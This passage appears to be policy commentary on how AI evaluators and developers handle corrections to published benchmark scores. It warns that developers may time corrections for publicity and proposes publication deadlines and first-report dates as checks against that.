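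Evaluators can reasonably treat small corrections differently from large ones, but they shouldn't hide them. An evaluator could collect changes too small to affect a ranking or a decision and publish them together every three months. It should announce larger ones immediately, with the affected conclusion in the title. It needs to decide in advance which errors count as small, because it will be tempted to call an embarrassing error small.

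Developers can also time corrections for better publicity. A developer that finds its score was two points too low can hold the correction until a rival launches a model, then publish it and take back first place. If the score was two points too high, it can wait for its own next launch, when few people will care about the old model. Both corrections would be accurate, and an outsider would have trouble proving that the developer had timed them for publicity.

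A developer would have less room to delay unfavorable corrections if it promised to publish every significant correction within ten working days of confirming the error. It could still delay the confirmation, so each notice should also give the date when someone first reported the error. Over a few years, readers could use those dates to see whether the developer took longer to confirm errors that had made its models look better.
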